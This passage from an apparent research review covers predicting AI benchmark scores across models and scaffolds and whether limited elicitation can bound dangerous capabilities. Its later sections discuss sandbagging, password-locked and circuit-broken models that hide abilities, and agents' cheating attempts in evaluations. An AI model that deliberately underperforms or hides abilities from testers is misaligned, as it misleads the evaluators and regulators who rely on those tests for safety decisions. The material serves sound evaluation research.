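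AUC measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. Suppose the predicted chances of success on three tasks are 90%, 60% and 20%, which gives an expected score of 57%. Halving all three lowers the expected score to 28% but doesn't change the order of the tasks, so the AUC stays the same. An AUC of 0.930 therefore doesn't mean a predicted score will be close to the real one.

This result is also only weak evidence that the contributions of model and scaffold actually add together. Ge and colleagues tried other ways of combining the two numbers, this time hiding individual results instead of whole agents. Adding the numbers gave an AUC of 0.939, while using only the larger one gave 0.937, even though it implies a very different theory of how agents work.

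Another experiment gives a better idea of the error in a score. Ge and colleagues compared the predicted ability with the ability estimated from a full run for 30 combinations of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified. The average error was 0.79 in log-odds, about as large as the effect of the scaffold in the example above. If the predicted chance of success on a task is 60%, an error of that size would mean the true chance is about 40% or 77%.

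A tester who knew nothing about a combination in advance could do as well as the prediction by running about ten randomly chosen tasks. By about 40 tasks, the prediction no longer gave a noticeable advantage. Ge and colleagues say a full run of the benchmark's 500 tasks costs $350 to $500, so 40 tasks would cost roughly $30 to $40. When a tester has access to the target setting, a small trial is usually the better choice. The prediction is more useful for deciding which of many combinations to try.

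The method also requires earlier results for both the model and the scaffold, so it can't predict scores for a newly released model or for a company's private scaffold that no other model has used. One earlier result may not be enough. In one of their analyses, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once, so the data could not separate the quality of each of those scaffolds from that of the model it ran. Scaffolds that appeared only once, with a strong model, tended to get high values.

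A scaffold's value may not carry over to other benchmarks either. Claude Code ranked 65th of the 72 scaffolds, based only on data from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.5 did better in several other scaffolds. On CORE-Bench, the same model did far better in Claude Code than in the leaderboard's standard scaffold, which a prediction based on Claude Code's Terminal-Bench value would have missed.

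If no agent has attempted a benchmark, the method must also estimate how hard its tasks are. Ge and colleagues predicted difficulty from ratings by two models. Claude Opus 4.6 rated each task on features such as the specialised knowledge it requires and the complexity of its reference solution, and GPT-5.4 rated the surrounding code. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems, the AUC was 0.696, compared with 0.571 for a baseline and 0.913 for a model fitted to all the data. On GSO, where agents try to speed up existing programs, the figures were 0.743, 0.637 and 0.912. Ge and colleagues call the predicted difficulties a coarse first estimate, and warn that model and scaffold may stop being independent as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

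### General capability as a bridge

The additive method gives each scaffold a fixed effect. An older approach allows a prompt or scaffold to help strong models more or less than weak ones. It summarises a model's general capability in one or a few numbers, then estimates how those numbers relate to scores in the target setting.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected scores on common benchmarks for 77 base models, which are models not yet trained to follow instructions. It then applied principal component analysis, a technique that compresses many correlated scores into a few numbers. A single number accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three accounted for about 97%.

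The next step is to run some of the models in the target setting and fit a curve. With a single capability number S, the curve is

log-odds of success = a + b × S

where a and b depend on the setting. Suppose a tester finds log-odds of −1 + S with a plain prompt and −1.5 + 2S with a prompt that asks for a chain of thought. A weak model with S = 0 would solve 27% of the tasks with the plain prompt and 18% with chain of thought. A stronger one with S = 2 would solve 73% and 92%. A tester who had measured only the weak model would have concluded that chain of thought does harm.

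Ruan and colleagues report that their curves reliably predicted how much larger models gain from chain of thought, even when they fitted the curves only to models weaker than Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023. They report the same for self-consistency, in which the tester samples several answers and keeps the most common one. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on two sets of agent tasks.

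These results come from models that are now more than two years old. The method also needs results from the target setting, usually from weaker models. Ruan and colleagues suggest that 10 to 20 models are enough. But if a new scaffold is too demanding for any weak model to score above zero, their scores can't be used to fit a curve.

### Separate curves for weak and strong elicitation

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to forecast the scores of models that did not exist yet. They measured general capability by Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose which of two models' responses they prefer. They fitted a straight line to predict the best available model's rating from the release date, and an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from the rating. Together, the two fits give an expected score for a future date.

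The same rating could lead to very different scores, depending on the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the study's own simple scaffold, which had a command line, a Python shell and a file-editing tool, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The best public scaffold known to use that model solved 62.2%, a difference of 1.2 in log-odds. The best scaffolds gave the model more tools or computing power, and often had instructions written for the benchmark.

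Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts. They fitted the low-elicitation curve to results from 17 models in their own scaffold, and the high-elicitation curve to those results combined with the best ones from public leaderboards. The low-elicitation curve is easy to interpret because only the model changes. The high-elicitation curve is closer to what people can actually achieve, but nearly every point on it comes from a different scaffold, so it mixes progress in models with progress in scaffolds.

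The gap between the two curves also depends on how much work other people have put into a benchmark. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, but 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In log-odds, the gap is 1.7 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.5 on Cybench. They attribute the smaller gap to a lack of effort on Cybench so far. A tester who took 0.5 as the most that good elicitation could add on cyber tasks would therefore underestimate the model's potential.

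### Checking the forecasts for January 2026

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to 23 February 2026. The best score in January was therefore at most 80.9%, so the high-elicitation forecast of 87% was at least six points too high.

An error of this size is about what one should have expected. Pimpale and colleagues had tested their method by fitting it to older models and predicting newer ones, and the root-mean-square error for the best models at each time was 9.5 percentage points. That test used question-and-answer benchmarks instead of agent tasks, and some of its prediction periods were as short as two months, so a longer forecast for agents could easily have had a larger error.

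Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the miss. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not consistently solve them. At least 59.4% of those had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions or checked for features the task never mentioned. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, so 87% would have been out of reach. The forecasting curve assumed that scores could reach 100%.

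Models did solve some of the flawed problems, though, apparently with help from their training data. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For certain tasks, all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. Flawed tests therefore lowered the best score while leaked solutions raised it, and it is unclear how close the forecast would have been on a benchmark without either problem.

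The slow progress on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean that models had almost stopped improving at programming. On the public part of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. (OpenAI has since audited that benchmark for similar flaws.)

The low-elicitation forecast of 54% is harder to check because it describes a leading model of January 2026 in the researchers' own simple scaffold, while OpenAI's figures are the best scores in any scaffold. The forecast was probably too low. Pimpale and colleagues called it conservative, partly because they had fitted their curves mostly to models that developers had not yet trained to reason at length. METR's later comparison also suggests that it was too low, since Opus 4.5 did about as well in a plain loop as in Claude Code. If strong models now lose less in a simple scaffold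 than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, the low- and high-elicitation curves should be closer together than forecast.

### Reweighting by task type

Sometimes the model and scaffold stay the same, and only the mix of tasks changes. A benchmark might consist mainly of short tasks, while a company needs help mostly with long ones. Suppose a model solves 90% of short tasks and 30% of long ones. If 80% of the tasks are short, its overall score is

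0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

If only 30% are short, the same success rates give

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30% = 48%

The ranking of models can also change. A second model that solves 75% of short tasks and 50% of long ones would score 70% on the benchmark, below the first model's 78%, but 57.5% at the company, above the first model's 48%.

Researchers in causal inference have worked out when this calculation is valid. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) study transportability, the question of when a result from an experiment on one population also holds in another where no experiment is possible. In their method, researchers draw a diagram of the causes at work and mark where the two populations may differ. A set of rules then determines whether the result can be carried over and which measurements are needed from each population. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability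 of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) includes examples in which the differences rule out a transfer.

Applied to the reweighting example, the condition is that once we know a task's type, nothing else that differs between the two settings affects the chance of success. In symbols, with a star for the target setting,

P*(success) = sum over types of P(success | type) × P*(type)

The success rates come from the benchmark, and the mix of types comes from the company. The company can work out its mix from its records, without running the model.

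Changing the scaffold usually violates the condition. Suppose the company's software deletes older messages, as one of the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses did. Success on short tasks might stay the same while success on long ones drops from 30% to 10%. The overall score would then be 34% instead of the predicted 48%. The condition can also fail when the task types are too broad. If "long" means two hours on the benchmark and two days at the company, the 30% doesn't apply at the company, even with the same software.

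Narrower types help with the second problem but leave fewer tasks of each type. Even with two types, reweighting can make an estimate much less certain. If the benchmark has 80 short tasks and 20 long ones, the standard error of the original 78% is about three percentage points. For the reweighted 48% it is about seven, because most of the estimate now depends on the 20 long tasks. A 95% interval would run from roughly 34% to 62%.

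A tester can combine reweighting with the additive method when both the scaffold and the mix of tasks change. Suppose the new scaffold adds 0.8 to the log-odds of success on every task, which raises success from 90% to 95% on short tasks and from 30% to 49% on long ones. If short tasks make up 30% of the new mix, the predicted score is 63%. Adding 0.8 to the log-odds of the old scaffold's overall score on that mix, 48%, would give 67%, which is too high because it doesn't account for how little room the short tasks have to improve. The tester should therefore apply the scaffold's effect to each task or task type before averaging the results.

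### Prediction from transcripts

The methods described so far use only whether a model succeeded. When several models solve nearly every task, the benchmark is saturated, and its scores no longer show which model is better or how well any of them would do on harder tasks. But the models' transcripts, which record their reasoning, messages and tool use, still differ.

In October 2026, researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations published *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, which tests whether these differences are informative in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. For each half-year, the researchers used the previous half-year's models as references and selected the tasks that the best three had all solved. They then tried to predict how well newer models would do on the remaining, harder tasks, using only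 transcripts of those models solving the easier ones.

The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model reads two correct solutions to the same task and decides which came from the more capable model. The researchers calibrate the judge on reference models whose abilities they know. Suppose the log-odds that the judge picks a model rise by 0.5 for each extra point of ability. If the judge picks a new model over a reference model of ability 1 in 73% of comparisons, the log-odds are 1, and the new model's estimated ability is 1 + 1/0.5 = 3. The final estimate averages such comparisons over several reference models and benchmarks.

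For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the reference models. In the original units, the typical error was about 0.5 for pairwise judging and 1.2 for the baseline. The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that models don't improve from one half-year to the next. A simple trend based on release dates, like the one Pimpale and colleagues used, would have been a tougher comparison. Pairwise judging was significantly better than the baseline only in programming and cybersecurity.

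The researchers also used transcripts from one field to predict ability in another. The table gives the mean squared error for the two fields in which models work as agents, with tools:

| Source of the transcripts | Predicting programming | Predicting cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 2.52 | 1.16 |
| Science | 1.59 | 0.94 |
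| Baseline without transcripts | 2.14 | 1.39 |

Programming and cybersecurity transcripts predicted ability in each other's field well, and they predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as transcripts from those fields did. Mathematics and science transcripts did not significantly improve on the baseline when predicting ability in programming and cybersecurity. For programming, the error was higher with mathematics transcripts than with no transcripts.

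If this pattern holds, agent transcripts are more useful than written answers for predicting results in several fields. Tool use in the transcripts might explain this, but the evidence is mixed. When the researchers removed tool use, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.79 in cybersecurity but barely changed in programming. They note that the subject matter could also explain the pattern, and that separating the two explanations would require agent tasks and written questions from the same field.

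Reasoning was more consistently useful. Removing it raised the error three- to fourfold in programming, cybersecurity and science. This matters because companies often hide their models' reasoning from outsiders. The researchers also tested six commercial models with the reasoning hidden, on programming tasks only, and pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six.

The worst failure came in early 2025, when developers released the first models trained to reason at length. Judges calibrated on older models badly underestimated the new models' ability in mathematics. The mean squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three ordinary ones released in the same period. Hiding the reasoning from the judges reduced the error only to 3.37. Nobody could have predicted this failure from the judges' good performance on the reference models, because none of those models were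 trained to reason at length.

Judges may also respond to how a solution looks. In one example, two models correctly answered a physics question. The judge preferred the stronger model's answer because it included an explicit proof, but missed a mathematical error in it. A developer that trained its model to write shorter solutions might therefore lower the estimate without making the model less capable. More transcripts don't necessarily fix such biases, and in at least one case the predictions became worse as the judge compared more tasks.

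## Can a test with limited elicitation show what a model cannot do?

Before releasing a model, a company may have to argue that nobody could use it to break into a hospital's network. Its main evidence is usually that the model failed a set of hacking tests. A failure is evidence only about the setting in which it happened, so the company needs further premises to conclude that the model cannot carry out such an attack.

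### From a failed test to a missing ability

The argument rests on three premises, which Barnett and Thiergart set out for models that already exist. First, the testers must have thought of every route to harm. Second, the test tasks must be necessary steps, so that a model that fails them would also fail at the real harmful task. Third, the testers must have elicited as much of the model's ability as the threat requires.

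Each premise can fail on its own. Suppose the hospital test asks the model to find a flaw in a server's source code. An attacker might instead have the model write convincing emails to the staff, a route the testers never considered. The model might get into the server by guessing a weak password, in which case it didn't need to find the flaw. Or it might be able to find the flaw if it could run the program, but the testers gave it only the source code.

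Ordinary statistics account for chance but not for these problems. If a model fails 60 independent attempts at a task, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 5%, but only in the setting of the test. At a 5% success rate, someone who can make 50 independent attempts still has a 92% chance of at least one success. A claim about what a model cannot do should therefore state the number of attempts along with the rest of the setting.

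A test with limited elicitation can greatly underestimate what a model can do. In an example from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold. Project Naptime, a new scaffold for security research, then raised the same model's success rate to 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give this example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* and conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds. They argue that more thorough testing would not change this, because there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has got the best out of a model.

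Misuse is a partial exception. A tester only has to get at least as much out of a model as any attacker could, even if the model could do more. That supports a weaker claim than "the model cannot do this", but one that may be possible to establish.

### What a person could draw out, and what a model might do by itself

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. Generalization-bounding elicitation does the same for what the model might do if something it encounters in use unlocks dangerous behaviour that the test did not. In both cases, the tester uses a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous as the person or model of concern.

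To bound what human adversaries could do with a model, the developer compares their labour and skill with those of its red team (people who attack a system in order to test it). In Redwood's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model, and each member is probably more skilled. Outsiders may later publish better scaffolds, but the red team can read the same publications and repeat its tests. Barnett and Thiergart add that developers can give testers advantages that the public lacks, such as fine-tuning or a version of the model without safety training.

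The comparison is much weaker against a government with specialist staff, whose abilities are partly secret. It also depends on the model staying on the developer's servers. If someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, attackers can fine-tune the model too, and the developer can no longer withdraw it when a better scaffold appears. Redwood doubts that any red team could stand in for the whole machine-learning research community.

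Skilled staff alone cannot establish the limits of a model's own behaviour, because the model may be underperforming. It might have an aversion to harmful tasks, or imitate what a person would write when a less human approach would work better. It might also be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly to look safe. A common remedy is to test a helpful-only version, trained to follow instructions without refusing. If an aversion to harm affects many tasks, this training will probably reveal and remove it. The training may miss sandbagging, though, because sandbagging may be confined to a few important tasks that never come up in it.

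The developer then has to show either that sandbagging is unlikely or that further training would remove it. Redwood suggests three kinds of evidence that it is unlikely: the model cannot work out a sandbagging strategy, its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as expected. If a model sandbags on a few tasks, the odd results may stand out. If it sandbags on many, its developers will notice that it is weak and train it to do better. But for some abilities nobody knows what score to expect, so a low one would not look odd. The evidence that a model cannot work out a sandbagging strategy also gets weaker as models improve.

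To show that training would remove sandbagging, the developer fine-tunes the model on some dangerous tasks and tests it on others. Suppose the developer randomly divides ten tasks into five for training and five for testing. One of the test tasks is colluding with another AI system, and the model does badly at it. The model may be unable to collude, or it may be sandbagging only on collusion, in which case there was no sandbagging on the five training tasks for the training to correct. Random division reliably produces similar training and test sets only when there are many tasks.

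The training also needs examples or rewards that favour the model's best performance. If people write the examples, the model learns to work as people do, which may not be its best method. For example, in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem, because it rewards success however the model achieves it. But a model could avoid trying the strategies that work, so that the training never rewards them. Redwood thinks human overseers could often counter this by telling the model which strategy to try.

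Given these arguments, a bound on what amateurs can get the model to do is much easier to support than a bound on what the model itself can do. A developer can support the first by documenting who tested the model, for how long and with what access. The second depends on claims about how training changes a model's behaviour, so it needs experiments on models that are known to underperform.

### Testing elicitation on models with a hidden ability

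Researchers train password-locked models to hide an ability they have. Such a model does well on a task when the prompt contains a certain password and badly when it doesn't. The tester tries to recover the ability without the password. Because the researchers know how well the model does with the password, they can measure how much of the gap the tester closed. Redwood credits the idea to Greenblatt and colleagues' *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*.

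*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, activation steering (changing the model's internal signals while it runs) and fine-tuning as ways to recover abilities hidden in locked models. Hofstätter and colleagues tested ordinary password-locked models and a kind they made harder to unlock by adapting circuit breaking, a safety technique that disrupts a model's internal representations when it starts to produce unwanted output. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model.

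So a tester who had tried prompting only on the multiple-choice questions might have trusted prompting too much. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever testers have the access to do it. Fine-tuning changes the model, so it can undo a lock that no prompt gets past. Lack of access often prevents this, because outside testers may be able to send prompts to a commercial model but not train it.

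Redwood describes three limits to experiments of this kind. First, researchers trained all the models to underperform. A model that came to hide an ability without such training might use a different mechanism, which fine-tuning might not undo. Second, a capable model might underperform in the experiment itself. Third, researchers can check only the recovery of abilities they already know about, because they have to measure the unlocked performance first. Success with several kinds of lock would reduce the first worry. Redwood argues that training should remove sandbagging quickly however it arose, because "do not sandbag" is a simple lesson, but this is a prediction about models that nobody has yet been able to study.

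Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so a good score afterwards doesn't prove that the model had the ability before. This hardly matters for estimating the most that attackers could do if they can fine-tune the model themselves, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether the released model has hidden abilities.

### Deciding which failures count

When a model fails a task, a tester can look at why. METR (2024) published guidelines that divide failures into three groups by how easily someone could fix them:

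| Type of failure | Example | What the tester does on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cut off part of the instructions | Fixes it and reruns the task, or counts the task as solved |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Leaves it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Fixes it, or leaves it after trying to fix it on practice tasks |

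A failure caused by a tradeoff is easy to fix on one task, but the fix may hurt performance on others. For example, a model told to hurry may finish a long task but make careless mistakes on a short one. Spurious failures, such as refusals, have fixes that help on almost every task. A little fine-tuning can usually remove refusals.

The tester first works on a set of practice tasks, fixing the most important causes of failure until all the major ones are gone, or until new ones keep appearing after the top five are fixed. The model attempts the final test only after this. Suppose it solves 40 of 100 tasks, for a plain score of 40%, and the 60 failures consist of 20 spurious ones, 15 tradeoffs and 25 real ones. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the score to 60%, and counting the tradeoffs too raises it to 75%. The model would probably have failed some of those 35 tasks for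 another reason after the fix, so 75% is likely to be too high, but for someone who wants an upper limit, an overestimate is safer than an underestimate.

METR's rules also make it harder for a developer to get a low score on purpose. Dropping or rerunning faulty attempts should never lower the total score, and METR treats any decrease as a sign of manipulation. Reviewers should be able to tell from the transcripts why each failed run failed. The testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so.

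METR had not tested these guidelines when it published them, though they may be sensible. It had not run a full evaluation by this method or confirmed that failures fall into the three groups, and it described its advice as reasoned guesses. Spurious failures are also hard to tell from real ones in advance. A tester in 2024 might have called GPT-4 Turbo's failures on buffer overflows real, because fixing them took a specialised scaffold that nobody had yet built.

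*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute's checklist for testers, describes how the institute's researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study and keep the tasks they use to tune a prompt separate from those on which they report results. They also record both failed and successful attempts at elicitation. This makes a bound on a model's capability more credible, because a record of twelve scaffolds that didn't help would be better evidence than a record of one.

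UK AISI also varies the elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A model might then have one limit for an amateur with a chat window and a higher one for a well-funded group that can run many agents at once. These are human-bounding limits in Redwood's sense, and they are more useful to a policymaker than a single limit for an unspecified attacker.

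### How large should a safety margin be?

Even careful testers will miss some of what a model can do, so they can add a safety margin to the result. METR (2024), in a companion report on post-training enhancements, gives two reasons for adding a margin. The developer may improve its prompts, tools and fine-tuning before the next round of tests, and malicious or reckless outsiders may do the same, particularly if they steal the weights. To estimate how large the margin should be, METR measured how much a modest amount of extra work improved agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

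An older measure, the compute-equivalent gain, expresses such improvements in terms of training compute. Davidson and colleagues introduced it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Eli and Joel explain it in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* as the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement.

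Suppose each doubling of training compute adds 0.3 to a model's log-odds of success, and a new scaffold raises its score from 40% to 60%. That is a gain of 0.81 in log-odds, which is equivalent to 2.7 doublings, or about 6.5 times the training compute. UK AISI cites research estimating that gains from elicitation are equivalent to five to twenty times the training compute.

The common unit lets a tester compare a web browser with a better prompt, or either one with the next generation of models. If a developer expects a dangerous ability to appear with four times the compute, a scaffold equivalent to 6.5 times the compute could bring it out in the existing model. But the figure applies only to the tasks used to measure it. A tool that supplies today's news helps a model answer questions about that news more than any amount of training would, but it doesn't help with algebra. Two enhancements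 that are each equivalent to five times the compute may not be equivalent to 25 times together, because they may fix the same mistakes.

A margin can also be set directly in log-odds, using gaps that researchers have already observed. The last column below applies three such gaps to a model that solves 10% of a set of dangerous tasks:

| Model and tasks | Weaker elicitation | Stronger elicitation | Gain in log-odds | 10% would become |
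|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 62.2% | 1.2 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench | 42% | 78% | 1.6 | 35% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows | 5% | 71% | 3.8 | 84% |

If the developer considers the model dangerous at 50%, the model stays below that threshold under the first two margins but not under the third. These gaps are also unusually large. METR, for example, found no clear gain when it moved Opus 4.5 from a plain scaffold to Claude Code. Nobody has a representative sample of gaps from which to estimate a figure such as a 95% margin, and the largest gap in the table came from cybersecurity, the field in which a margin matters most.

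METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025 shows how testers deal with this in practice. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then looked for ways in which it might have greatly underestimated the model:

| Version of the estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2 h 42 min |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
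| Cheating attempts counted as successes | 3 h 50 min |
| OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on a slightly different set of tasks | under 1 h |

METR also allowed up to 32 million tokens per task and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. None of these changes raised the estimate above the original interval. This is good evidence against a large gap of the kinds METR checked, but it can't rule out a gap from a scaffold that nobody has built.

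The case depended partly on two statements from OpenAI that METR assumed were true but did not verify. OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. An outside tester has little choice but to accept such statements, since only the developer knows what its engineers have tried.

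METR accepts that a different scaffold might give a longer time horizon, so the figure is a lower bound on what the model can do on such tasks. But while limited elicitation makes the estimate too low, clean, well-defined test tasks make it too high for messy real work. In METR's experience the second error is larger, so it treats its benchmark results as rough upper bounds on what a model will achieve in the world. For example, agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks made disastrous mistakes when they had to stock a vending machine.

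This is a reasonable judgement about autonomous agents in general, but it may not hold for a particular threat. Real computer systems can be messy and still contain flaws that are easier to exploit than those in a test. Barnett and Thiergart expect that models may sometimes perform much better in real applications than in a controlled test. Treating a benchmark score as an upper bound therefore requires evidence from the field in question, and METR's evidence comes mainly from software and office tasks.

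METR also needed a margin for models that OpenAI had not yet built, so it projected the time horizon forward. The 97.5th percentile of its projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. Most of the other projections it considered stayed below 20 hours, which METR thought was too short for a model to pose the dangers it was assessing, such as speeding up AI research tenfold. The projection assumed that there would be no sudden breakthrough and that time horizons would stay measurable. The second assumption became doubtful with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

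### An old limit and a new scaffold

A recent experiment shows how an estimated limit on a model's capability can prove wrong without any change to the model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks were 3,900 text questions from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. A typical question describes someone who leaves the room before another person moves an object, and asks where the first person will look for it. Each strong model saw 195 sample questions with their answers, tried out its scaffold on them and revised it about five times.

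| Setup | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, plain prompt | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (the larger model), plain prompt | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffolds it wrote for itself | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average of all 57 scaffolds | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, best scaffold | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold designed by people | 93.9% |

All 57 scaffolds beat the plain prompt. A tester who had used the plain prompt and concluded that GPT-5.4-mini could not answer 60% of these questions would have been wrong, and would have been wrong even about what the model could do with a scaffold of its own making. The average gain was 27.5 points. (The abstract's "0.49 to 0.91" refers to the best run.)

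But much of the gain comes from code that answers questions without asking the model. On BigToM, one of the four benchmarks, the wording often reveals whether a character saw the change, and a few rules can then produce the answer. In the scaffolds for which Qian and colleagues recorded the source of each answer, code or fixed rules handled about 94% of the BigToM questions. One scaffold answered every question on all four benchmarks this way, without using GPT-5.4-mini, so its score of 87.9% doesn't measure the model's abilities.

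Suppose a tester wants to bound what a human adversary could do with a model, and the model succeeds at a dangerous task using a scaffold. The tester can run the same scaffold with a much weaker model. If the weaker model also succeeds, the danger lies mainly in the scaffold, and withholding the stronger model would not prevent the harm.

The tasks are also narrow. Their questions follow regular patterns, and the strong models had labelled examples of each. Someone planning a real attack would rarely have 195 solved examples of it. A stronger target model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gained less. With five of the same scaffold writers, its score rose from 76.1% to 87.1% on average, and every writer lowered its score on at least one benchmark. The experiment shows that a plain prompt does not give an upper limit on what a model can do, but the 27.5-point gain would be a poor safety margin for hacking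 or biology evaluations.

### Margins and elicitation duties in company frameworks and EU rules

The first safety frameworks of the large AI companies relied on a different kind of margin. Testers look for precursor abilities, such as writing simple malicious code, that should appear well before the dangerous ability does. This gap is a safety buffer that gives the company time to add protections. Barnett and Thiergart report that the original versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework explicitly described this buffer. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework and a later version of Anthropic's policy relied on it implicitly.

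A buffer protects only against what happens between two rounds of testing. If the dangerous ability follows the precursor sooner than expected, the company may not detect it until the next round, and if both appear together, there is no warning. A new elicitation method can make both appear together, because it may improve them at once in a model that people are already using. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require companies to publish the assumptions behind their tests and defend them to outside experts, and to stop development if they cannot.

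Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose large-scale risks, the code calls for signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to guard against both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could do and the setting in which the company expects people to use the model. The code also calls for safety margins that account for the limits of the tests, but it gives no general figure for them.

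It also lets a company skip some steps, such as independent outside testing, for a model it can show to be at least as safe as one that has gone through the full process. This saves repeated work on models that differ little, but it carries a bound from one model to another, which is safe only if a new scaffold would not help the second model more than the first. The interactions between models and scaffolds on agent benchmarks suggest that companies should check this by running both models with the best scaffold available.

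Requiring a company to match the relevant attackers when it tests a model is meant to bound what people could get the model to do. A regulator can check this by asking who did the testing and with what resources. The duty to guard against deception addresses the risk that the model itself hides abilities from testers. Evidence on recovering hidden abilities is still limited because the experiments use models that researchers trained to hide them.

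### Limits reported in academic studies

Most claims about what AI cannot do come from academic papers that are not about safety. A medical study might test one model with a plain prompt and conclude that language models cannot diagnose a certain disease. Such a claim can go out of date when better models appear or when people learn to get better results from the same model.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far the models in such papers were behind the best ones available at the time. They used an AI model to read the titles and abstracts of papers published since 2022, and the full text where they could get it. They compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

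The size of the gap depends on when the researchers ran their tests, and fewer than a fifth of the full-text papers gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. They also tried other assumptions:

| Date of testing | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Assumed: day of publication | 14.84 |
| Assumed: 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| Assumed: 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
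| Stated in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 |

An earlier assumed date gives a smaller gap, because the best model available then was less advanced. The gap for papers that state a date is close to the gap for a one-year lag. Most researchers may test their models much more than 180 days before publication, in which case 10.45 is too high. But papers that state a date may also differ from the others. For example, they are far more common in medicine than in programming. Applying the 180-day rule to the 746 papers with known dates would help separate these explanations. Until then, the direction of the gap is much better established than its size.

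The gap facing a reader today is larger than any of these figures, since models have continued to improve after each test. The index also measures only the choice of model. The elicitation gap adds to this, and the papers rarely give enough information to judge it. Of 524 full-text papers on models that can reason at length, 21% reported whether reasoning was switched on. Of the papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had access to tools. Yet about half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general.

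Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones. The gap was 0.29 points smaller for the negative papers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So an old or cheap model is not by itself a reason to dismiss a negative finding. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies with newer models or better elicitation, which is the only way to find out which of the reported limits still hold.

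## Do safety scores from direct prompting hold when the model runs inside an agent?

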